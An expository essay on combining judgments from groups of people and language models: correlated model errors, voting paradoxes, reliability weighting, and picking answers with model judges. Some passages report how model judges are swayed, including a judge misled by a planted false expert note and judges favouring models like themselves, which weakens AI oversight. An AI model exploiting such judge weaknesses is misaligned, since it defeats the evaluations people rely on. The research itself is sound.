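When errors are correlated, a group contains less independent information than its size suggests. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each member's error has variance v, the average of n errors has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of m independent members would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

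m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example with misleading cases, r is 0.125, so five voters are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, 25 to 6.3 and 101 to 7.5. No group with this correlation can be equivalent to more than 1/r, or 8, independent voters.

Language models make correlated errors even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more correlated errors. So did more accurate models,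 even when they came from different companies.

Some of this overlap may have innocent causes, such as a mistake in the answer key or one especially tempting wrong option. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no moral questions, because two models that are both wrong on such a question must have given the same answer. The relevant measure there is how often both are wrong.

In a test closer to moral judgment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. But every model is compared with the same human rating, so an unusual human rating makes all the models appear to err in the same direction. Any study that scores models' moral judgments against human labels will have the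 same problem.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula for the effective number to models that judge which of two answers is better. They created their main panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two kinds of instructions. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested newer and stronger models on 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench collection.

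| Panel | Average judge right (%) | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Six frontier models and five open models | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

If the five open models had made independent errors at the same average accuracy, their majority would have been right about 78 per cent of the time. Three independent judges at 92 per cent would have reached 98 per cent. In both cases the actual vote achieved only part of the gain that Condorcet's formula predicts. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection built for safety training, the three frontier judges averaged 71 per cent, but their majority scored only 68 per cent. That difference is about nine pairs and may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

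The effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out. The mixed panel contains far more independent information than the three frontier judges, but it scored lower on RewardBench because its extra members are weak. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71 per cent.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their average correlation. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a lower limit on the error of an infinitely large group whose members all have accuracy a:

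lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the members' underlying tendencies to err. If a is 0.6 and ρ is 0.2, the limiting error is 29 per cent, so even an infinite crowd is right only 71 per cent of the time, about as often as seven independent voters would be. The correlation between the members' actual right and wrong answers is about 0.13 here, almost the same as in the example with misleading cases, but the ceiling there was 75 per cent.

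Turkmen and colleagues also prove that a panel of the most accurate models is best if the models' errors are independent. If the errors are not independent, a weaker model that fails on different questions can help the panel more than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes.

Such a model is difficult to spot by reading its answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked which pairs of models failed together on ten other sets of questions. Pairs whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers were similar. A measure based on file compression predicted shared errors better. It reflects how much space a program saves by compressing two models' texts together, after allowing for how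 often each character occurs. Pairs furthest apart on this measure had roughly half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the closest pairs, though the relationship was modest overall.

None of these four studies used moral dilemmas. The closest moral evidence is Machidon and colleagues' finding that three commercial models agreed with one another about moral reasons more than they agreed with people. Either correlated errors or shared insight could produce this pattern, and we can't tell which without a right answer to check against.

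### Voting on reasons as well as verdicts

A committee usually has to explain its verdict, so it also needs a view on the reasons. For example, all its members might accept the rule that the doctors may keep the diagnosis from the mother if and only if telling her would do serious harm and she would rather not know.

| | Telling her would do serious harm | She would rather not know | The doctors may keep it from her |
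|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Social worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member applies the rule correctly, but the group, voting by majority, accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This happens because a different majority accepts each condition, and only the social worker accepts both.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses cases in which each reason for a conclusion has majority support but the conclusion does not. Legal scholars first noticed such cases in courts with several judges. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the sacrifice,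 even though two of the three believe each condition is met.

They also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that must judge two propositions, such as "telling her would do serious harm" and "she would rather not know", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. One might reasonably require a procedure for combining the members' judgments to work for any set of individually consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition by applying the same rule to the votes on that proposition alone. No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

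The committee therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the conditions and apply the rule, but it would then keep the diagnosis from her even though two of its three members object. It could vote only on the verdict, but then it could not cite the majority's views about harm and her wishes as its reasons. Or it could overrule the majority on one of the conditions.

Condorcet's formula shows that the choice also affects accuracy. Suppose three members judge each condition independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If both conditions are met, a member reaches the right verdict only when she is right about both, which happens 36 per cent of the time. A vote on the verdict is then right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for votes on the conditions. If only one condition is met, the vote on the verdict does better, by 85 per cent to 77. Voting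 on the verdict favours "no" when a "yes" depends on several things being true. Members who are right more than half the time on every component of a moral question can still be right less than half the time on the question as a whole, and adding more of them then makes a vote on the verdict less accurate.

### Weighting models by estimated reliability

A simple vote gives every member equal weight, which wastes information if some members are much better judges than others. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, estimate weights for language models without an answer key. They took 42,501 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum and had a model summarise each one in neutral terms. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the act was under each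 of five moral outlooks, among them deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

The method assumes that each act is really either acceptable or unacceptable under a given outlook. It also assumes that each model's scores for acceptable acts follow a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, and that its scores for unacceptable acts follow another. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start by guessing that every model scores acceptable acts near 1 and unacceptable acts near 0.
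2. For each act, calculate the probability γ that it is acceptable. This is γ = π₁F₁/(π₁F₁ + π₀F₀), where π₁ and π₀ are the prior probabilities of the two labels. F₁ is the product, over all the models, of how likely each model's score would be if the act were acceptable, and F₀ is the same product if it were unacceptable.
3. Re-estimate each model's two curves. A model's new mean for acceptable acts is Σγa/Σγ, where a is its score for each act. The variance uses the same weights, and the curve for unacceptable acts uses 1 − γ instead of γ.
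4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Models whose two curves are narrow and far apart have more influence. The method also adjusts for how each model uses the scale, which a plain average does not. GPT-3.5's average score was 0.55 for acts that the method classed as acceptable and 0.27 for the rest, while GPT-4o mini's averages were 0.66 and 0.42. A score of 0.5 is therefore evidence that an act is acceptable when it comes from GPT-3.5, by odds of about 2.7 to 1, but evidence against when it comes from GPT-4o mini, by about 1.6 to 1.

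Yuan and colleagues then measured how well each model agreed with the consensus, using an F1 score on which 100 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini scored between 78 and 89 depending on the outlook, whereas Llama 2 13B scored only 38 on deontology. But the consensus is made up of these same models' answers, so a high score means that a model agrees with its own group. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they aim for "coherence over correctness" and that they don't yet know how to recognise a better moral consensus.

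Only one test does not rely on agreement among the real models. It adds a fake model that scores each act 0 or 1 at random. With a plain average, the fake model agreed with the group's verdict more than any real model did, presumably because the real models' scores cluster near the middle and an extreme score outweighs them. The weighted method gave the fake model little weight, which is an advantage over averaging, but random noise is the easiest kind of error to detect. Step 2 multiplies the models' likelihoods together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. If three models share a bias, the algorithm will count their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence, rate all three as reliable and reduce the influence of a fourth that disagrees, even if the fourth is right.

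Yuan and colleagues also retrained Llama 2 13B's internal representation of the word "deontology" to bring its answers closer to the consensus, which raised its score from 38 to 59. They take improvements like this as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. Such improvements might equally show that the other models share a consistent pattern of answers, which a new or retrained model can learn to imitate.

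### When pooled answers look more orderly than they are

Voting can make a group of consistent people inconsistent, as the hospital committee found. Averaging can make inconsistent answers look like a settled set of values. The invented percentages below show how often a model judges one kind of wrong to be worse than another, in two sets of questions about the same three kinds.

| | Harm worse than unfairness | Unfairness worse than disloyalty | Harm worse than disloyalty |
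|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Second set | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 55 |

In the first set, the model usually treats harm as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, but disloyalty as worse than harm. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. The second set contains a cycle in the opposite direction, so no ranking fits it either. Averaging the two sets still gives a consistent ranking, with harm worst and disloyalty least bad.

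Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for this effect in five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They wrote pairs of short scenarios from existing material, each scenario violating one of seven principles such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model rather than estimating it from repeated runs.

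A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted when the threshold was 90 per cent. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, could explain 13 sets. Swapping which scenario came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and second from last in the other.

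When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test at the 50 per cent threshold and the mixture test. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study did. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averaged answers, although it had failed on all 12 individual sets. None of the rankings from the averaged answers matched the ranking in any individual set.

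The individual sets, however, are far more orderly than chance would produce. If a coin decided each of the 21 choices, only about one set in 400 would give a consistent ranking, but 36 of the 60 did. Some variation between levels of severity may also be reasonable, since a mild betrayal and a grave one need not rank the same. And the models had to answer without first working through the problem, which may have made them less consistent than in ordinary use.

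Averaging over the two orders of presentation is also a sensible way to remove a bias towards whichever option comes first. But it is a mistake to read the pooled ranking as a description of how the model weighs values in a particular case. If a hospital consulted one of these models about one patient, the answer would come from a single set of choices in a single order, and the pooled ranking would predict it poorly.

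## Picking the best answer from several

Voting and averaging use every answer that a group produces. A group can also keep one answer and discard the rest. Suppose the hospital asks ten people to draft advice about the mother with cancer, and the chair of the ethics committee sends the doctors the draft she likes best. None of the ten saw anyone else's draft, so the winner would have written the same advice without the other nine. Any improvement over a typical draft is therefore a selection gain, though the doctors may credit it to the committee's collective wisdom.

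### The size of the gain

If the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 94 per cent of drafts. A reader who saw only this draft would think very highly of its author.

The chair gains this much only if she can always tell which draft is best. Let r be the correlation between her scores and the drafts' true quality, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. If the two are jointly normal, each draft's quality is

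quality = r × score + remainder

where the remainder is whatever her score misses, and averages zero at every score. The highest of her ten scores averages 1.54, so the quality of her pick averages r × 1.54. If r is 0.3, this is only 0.46.

| Drafts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain if r = 0.6 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
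| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

A better judge helps more here than more drafts. Choosing from ten drafts with the judge whose correlation is 0.6 improves the answer more than choosing from a hundred with the judge whose correlation is 0.3.

A correlation as low as 0.3 is plausible for a language model acting as judge. In *Play Favorites* (2025), model judges' ratings of completeness and helpfulness correlated with human ratings at above 0.4, but the match was weaker for qualities that people agreed about less. People probably agree less about moral soundness too.

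The chair's own score for the winning draft is not evidence of how well she judges, because it averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean even if r is zero and she is in effect picking at random. If she both selects the draft and rates it, she will report a large gain whether or not there is one.

### Three scores from one set of answers

Selection is easiest to study when questions have known answers. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a vote over many answers succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, while a perfect judge needs it to appear only once. If a model is right in 20 per cent of its runs, ten runs will include at least one right answer 89 per cent of the time, even if a wrong answer usually wins the vote.

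So it matters which score a study reports. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. These are not moral questions, but they have an answer key, so we can compare the scores directly.

| | Per cent correct | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer picked whenever any model gave it | 98.4 | The answer key |
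| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5 | To know which model is best |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3 | All 15 answers |
| Average model | 74.6 | One model's answer |

The score of 98.4 in the first row is no evidence that the 15 models jointly know almost everything on the test. Manrique and colleagues come close to saying they do when they write that the collective "knows" the answer although no unsupervised rule can recover it. But 15 people guessing blindly would include at least one right answer on 98.7 per cent of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The models were clearly not guessing on most questions, since all 15 were right on 31 per cent of them. However, one question that only a single model got right was about a government resolution that nobody had given the models, so that answer may well have been luck.

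The vote scored about ten points higher than the average model, but four of the models scored higher than the vote. Voting could not do better because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

The best model was also chosen for its high score, so some of its lead could be luck. But Gemini's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant, so a user who had tested all 15 on earlier questions would probably have picked it too. Choosing a member this way is legitimate, but it requires a record of right and wrong answers.

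Selection can also work when the judge doesn't have the answer key. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scored several attempts at each problem and kept the one it scored highest. This raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points on a set of software repairs, and by 18.5 and 21.3 points on two mathematics competitions. We know these gains are real because each problem has a test or a known answer that doesn't depend on the judge.

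### DeliberationBench

In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) report results that appear to count heavily against discussion. They had five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, draft answers to 270 questions of fact, reasoning and specialist knowledge. They then tried three discussion procedures. In the first, GPT-4o mini ranked the five drafts without knowing which model had written each one. In the second, a model scored the drafts on several criteria. In the third, each draft had a defender. The defenders exchanged opening statements, rebuttals and closing statements, and GPT-4o then chose a winner.

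In the baseline, GPT-4o just read the five drafts and picked one. Over three runs of all 270 questions, the baseline won 82.5 per cent of the time, the debate 13.8 per cent, the blind ranking 3.2 per cent and the scoring by criteria 0.6 per cent.

All four methods return one of five drafts, so the experiment compares ways of selecting a draft. None lets a model revise its draft or write a new one, though these possibilities are the main reasons to expect discussion to help. Kaushal and Singh suggest that discussion loses information when a model has to synthesise several drafts, but none of their methods includes this step.

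A more serious problem is that GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answer and decided which method's answer won. A judge with consistent preferences will usually favor the draft it has already picked, even if those preferences are unrelated to accuracy. The losing methods' results fit this explanation. The debate, where GPT-4o also made the final choice, did much better than the blind ranking, where GPT-4o mini chose.

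When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the contest instead, it agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4 per cent of all verdicts, and on 78.1 per cent of those the baseline had won. This is some reassurance, but Haiku was also one of the five models writing drafts. Every question had a reference answer, which allowed a better check, but Kaushal and Singh do not report how often each method was correct. They describe the contest as a series of comparisons between one procedure and the baseline, yet the four win rates add up to about 100 per cent, as they would if each question had a single winner among the four.

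In the baseline, a judge picks from five drafts written by weaker models, so the experiment doesn't show that one model working alone would have beaten the group. It also doesn't show that discussion makes answers less accurate. But it gives a reason to try direct picking before staging a debate, since the debate used about two and a half times as much text.

### Why moral answers are harder to select

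A researcher could settle the doubts about DeliberationBench by checking the winning answers against the reference answers. A moral question may have no comparable answers to check against. Suppose some of the ten drafts advise telling the mother everything and others advise waiting. A chair who cares most about patients' autonomy will pick a draft that advises telling her, and a chair who cares most about sparing her distress will pick one that advises waiting. Both will sincerely report that their pick is far better than the average draft.

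At least one of them may have a negative r, meaning that she tends to give worse drafts higher scores. If her r is −0.3, her pick from ten drafts will on average be 0.46 standard deviations worse than a random one, and giving her more drafts will make it worse. As with Condorcet's voters, people can't tell from the procedure alone whether it is making the result better or worse.

Expert criteria reduce this problem but do not remove it. *MOREBENCH* tested model judges on 100 examples, and the best, GPT-5, scored 77.5 out of 100 on the group of answers it handled worst. It only had to decide whether an answer met a given criterion, which is much easier than deciding which of two moral answers is sounder.

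Model judges also have moral leanings. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose between answers that took opposite sides on questions from the World Values Survey. Some were general language models and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Without any information about the user, the models leaned strongly towards secular answers, and towards long and confident ones, although about 54 per cent of the survey's respondents fall on the traditional side of its scale. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. A judge like this could pick a draft about the mother because it sounds assured.

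Some of these leanings come from the base model the judge was trained from, so choosing that model also means choosing some of the judge's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma, even after controlling for the training data.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three model judges to score political answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The judges agreed closely, but their average score for an answer the researchers wrote to be balanced was 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a clearly left-wing answer and −62.3 for a clearly right-wing one. The answer meant to be balanced may have leaned left, and there is no neutral way to check. Judges agreed much less in *Framing the Narrative*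 (2026), where pairs of them put an answer in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 61 to 72 per cent of the time.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

In many experiments, the model that judges the answers also wrote one of them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with their authorship hidden. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted when the judges had no marking criteria, and weakened slightly when authorship was shown.

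This measure does not penalise a model for writing good answers, because it compares how different judges rank the same answer. But it can't show that a model recognises its own work and favours it. A model that is wrong about a drug will repeat the mistake in its answer and then, as a judge, find the answer correct. On questions with known answers, Kim and colleagues found that judges marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake themselves, and could not credit right answers to questions they had got wrong.

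*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference reflects judges' confusion on hard questions. Judges often vote for their own wrong answers when they find a question hard, but they may vote for anybody's wrong answers in those cases. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. This control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

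The direction of the bias also varies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had rated as about equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders of presentation. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a similar answer by another model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 19 and 42 per cent. A researcher therefore has to test each judge and can't apply a standard discount for self-preference.

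For moral questions, it makes little practical difference whether a judge favours its own work or shares the author's beliefs. A model that gives great weight to outcomes will write answers that do the same, and will probably find them convincing as a judge. If it selects from a mixed group's answers, the result may reflect its own outlook but be presented as the group's.

Using an outside judge doesn't fully solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026),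 in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models without showing any judge its own answers. Judges still gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

### Cherry-picking in reports

Researchers also select when they decide what to publish, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a group of models is right 70 per cent of the time with or without discussion. A researcher tries 20 versions of the procedure, varying the roles, the number of rounds and the wording of the instructions, and tests each on a different set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or nearly 79 per cent. An honest researcher can easily report such a score by adjusting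 a procedure until it seems to work and then publishing that version.

Transcripts are even easier to select. If one discussion in fifty happens to end with an answer that seems wiser than any its members began with, a researcher who runs 200 discussions will have about four such transcripts, any of which would make a persuasive example. To learn how often discussion helps, readers need to know how many discussions the researcher ran and how they chose the one they published.

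The choice of test gives researchers further freedom, particularly on moral questions. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) concluded that 44 per cent of the lists of expert criteria in *MOREBENCH* broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar explain their reasons and may well be right, but a researcher who chose between the two versions after seeing the results could shift scores by about 18 points. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the judging panel also changed the outcome of 18.5 per cent of comparisons between two answers.

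### How to guard against it

The first remedy is to write down the selection rules before seeing the results, including which version of the procedure counts, which cases to exclude and who will judge. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth family of models because it returned a tie in 88.5 per cent of its comparisons, using criteria they had set before calculating any bias. Without such criteria, readers could reasonably wonder whether the family was dropped because it spoiled the result.

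Testing on new cases is the best protection against reporting a version that scored well by luck. In the 20-procedure example, the winner would fall back to about 70 per cent on new questions. Awuni and colleagues assigned 134 of their 200 prompts to exploration and 66 to confirmation before starting their analysis. Anyone who tries many ways of running a moral discussion could split their dilemmas in the same way, though the new dilemmas would still need a reference standard.

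Judges should also not know who wrote each answer or what the researcher hopes to find. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database transfer had arrived, but still marked the run as a failure after reading a false note from a supposed expert. Hiding the writers' names is worthwhile, but Ansari and colleagues' judges preferred their own answers even without seeing any names. A researcher also can't hide everything that might sway a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding a plausible explanation changed judges' verdicts on answers about images, even though the answers stayed the same. In a moral answer, the explanation can't be hidden because it is part of what the judge has to assess.

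One model should select the answer and another should score it, and neither should come from the same family as the models that wrote the answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used a judge from a family it was not testing. It also repeated the scoring with a second company's model, hid the countries' names as a check, and compared the judge's scores with people's. Asking judges to assess points such as accuracy and clarity separately may also help, as Yang and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average.

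On moral questions, the judges should also have different outlooks, and their choices should be reported separately. If a judge who prioritizes autonomy and one who prioritizes preventing distress both prefer asking the mother how much she wants to know, their agreement is harder to attribute to either outlook. If they pick different drafts, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. For a fair comparison, if the group chooses from ten drafts, a single reasoner should also get ten drafts and the same judge.

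## What argument adds to a vote when the right answer is known

Voting, averaging and selection all use the members' answers without changing them, whereas argument can change them. If the nurse explains why she thinks the mother wants to know her diagnosis, a colleague who disagreed may realise that he was wrong, and the committee's next vote will improve. But he may have been right, and her argument may have persuaded him to accept a wrong answer.

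Researchers use questions with known answers to learn which of these happens more often. Argument is also most likely to help on such questions, because someone with the right answer can often prove it.

### The selection task

Some of the best evidence that argument helps comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but no letter on the back of the 4 could break it.

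According to *Reasoning as a social competence*, only about 10 per cent of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), describe a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil that compared people working alone with people in small groups. Of those working alone, 10 to 20 per cent solved the task, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of those who discussed it in groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large increases, from 9 to 50 per cent and from 20 to 63 per cent.

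Voting could not have produced these increases. If each of five people is right 20 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 6 per cent of the time. The results look more like what psychologists call "truth wins", in which the group adopts the right answer if even one member has understood the problem. At that rate, a group of five will include at least one member who is right 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Moshman and Geil's groups did slightly better than this, so some of them may have worked out an answer that no member had at first.

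Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results with their argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and assess their arguments, rather than to find the truth on their own. Someone thinking alone mostly looks for reasons to believe what she already believes, and accepts weak ones, but she judges other people's reasons more strictly. In a group that disagrees, people therefore have to convince critics who don't already believe their answer. Results from the selection task fit this theory but don't show how reasoning evolved, since people might be able to recognise a proof whatever reasoning evolved for.

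### Persuading by argument or by confidence

Another explanation is that groups follow their most confident member, who happens to be right on puzzles like this. Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They gave 42 students three trick problems. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a printed justification from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice or words like "obviously" to convey confidence.

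Students with a wrong answer switched in 45 per cent of cases after reading an argument for the right one. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for a wrong one. In later experiments, the least confident people were as likely to change their minds as the most confident. Group members with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even when somebody else was more confident.

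Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which argument should matter most, but they also review studies in which confidence mattered more. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In another study, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they weren't sure of it.

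### Averaging over several discussions

People can rarely prove an estimate the way they can prove the solution to a puzzle, but discussion may still improve it. In 2015, an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone gave revised estimates alone.

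The researchers had complete records for 280 groups. The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. They repeated the exercise with 20 groups of students in a laboratory, and the average of four of those groups' answers was more accurate than the average answer of all 5,180 people in the audience.

After discussion, the answer from one group of five was no better than the average of five people's first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than that of ten people's. The advantage began with three groups, whose average beat that of fifteen separate individuals. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging across groups could cancel more of their errors. Discussion also slightly reduced the bias that people shared, which averaging first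 estimates cannot do however many people take part.

A second try alone does not explain the gain, since revising reduced the error by less than 3 per cent on the questions that groups did not discuss. The researchers also simulated seven ways of combining the members' first estimates, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident members, and the groups' answers were more accurate than all seven. But the main result rests on four questions, all of which asked for a number.

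### When talking makes a group worse

The results are less encouraging for yes-or-no questions. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, asked 250 students to judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some groups of five voted without talking, and others first exchanged text messages for up to three minutes. Overall, chatting raised the groups' accuracy from 53 to 60 per cent.

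But Burdea and Woon found that the effect of chatting depended on how well students had judged the statements alone. Chatting raised group accuracy from 22 to 44 per cent on hard statements, where most students started out wrong, and lowered it from 92 to 83 per cent on easy ones.

A simple formula shows how discussion could do this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives it for language models, but it applies to people too. Let p be the share of members who are right before a round of discussion. Let a be the chance that discussion corrects a member who is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads a member who is right. The share who are right afterwards is

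p + (1 − p)a − pb

Discussion helps if the members it corrects, (1 − p)a, outnumber those it misleads, pb. This happens when p is below the threshold

p* = a/(a + b)

If a wrong member has a 0.3 chance of changing her mind in each round (a) and a right member has a 0.1 chance (b), the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts with 0.6 of its members right gains 0.12 and loses 0.06, so it rises to 0.66. A group that starts at 0.9 gains 0.03 and loses 0.09, so it falls to 0.84. Discussion hurts the better group because so few of its members are wrong, even though a wrong member is three times as likely to change her mind as a right one. Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to the threshold (a + b = 0.4), so with enough discussion both groups end up at about 0.75.

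The threshold depends heavily on b. In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, a was 0.45 and b was zero, which puts the threshold at 1, so discussion can only help.

The table compares the actual scores of Burdea and Woon's groups with what Condorcet's formula gives for five independent voters of the same individual accuracy. The formula seems to fit the results, but it doesn't explain the loss on easy statements, because it depends on the accuracy of individual members, which rose on those statements too.

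| Per cent correct | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes without chat | 77 | 52 | 33 |
| Group without chat | 92 | 52 | 22 |
| Five independent votes at that accuracy | 92 | 54 | 20 |
| Individual votes after chat | 81 | 57 | 44 |
| Group after chat | 83 | 56 | 44 |
| Five independent votes at that accuracy | 95 | 63 | 39 |

Without chat, the groups scored almost exactly as well as five independent voters would. After chat, they scored almost exactly as well as their individual members. The students knew more after talking, but they had also come to agree, which removed the benefit of counting five opinions. On easy statements, the groups lost more accuracy by agreeing than they gained from what they had learned. On hard ones, agreement did no harm, because most students were wrong and counting independent votes would have made the groups wrong even more often.

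Burdea and Woon call the split by difficulty exploratory because they could not know in advance which statements their students would find hard. The result also contradicted their prediction that chatting would either help on both easy and hard statements or exaggerate the effect of voting, by helping on easy statements and hurting on hard ones.

### Debate among language models

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a debate procedure for language models that many later studies have adopted. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, debate it for a few rounds and then vote. The procedure is appealing because a copy might detect an error in another copy's reasoning that it would have missed in its own.

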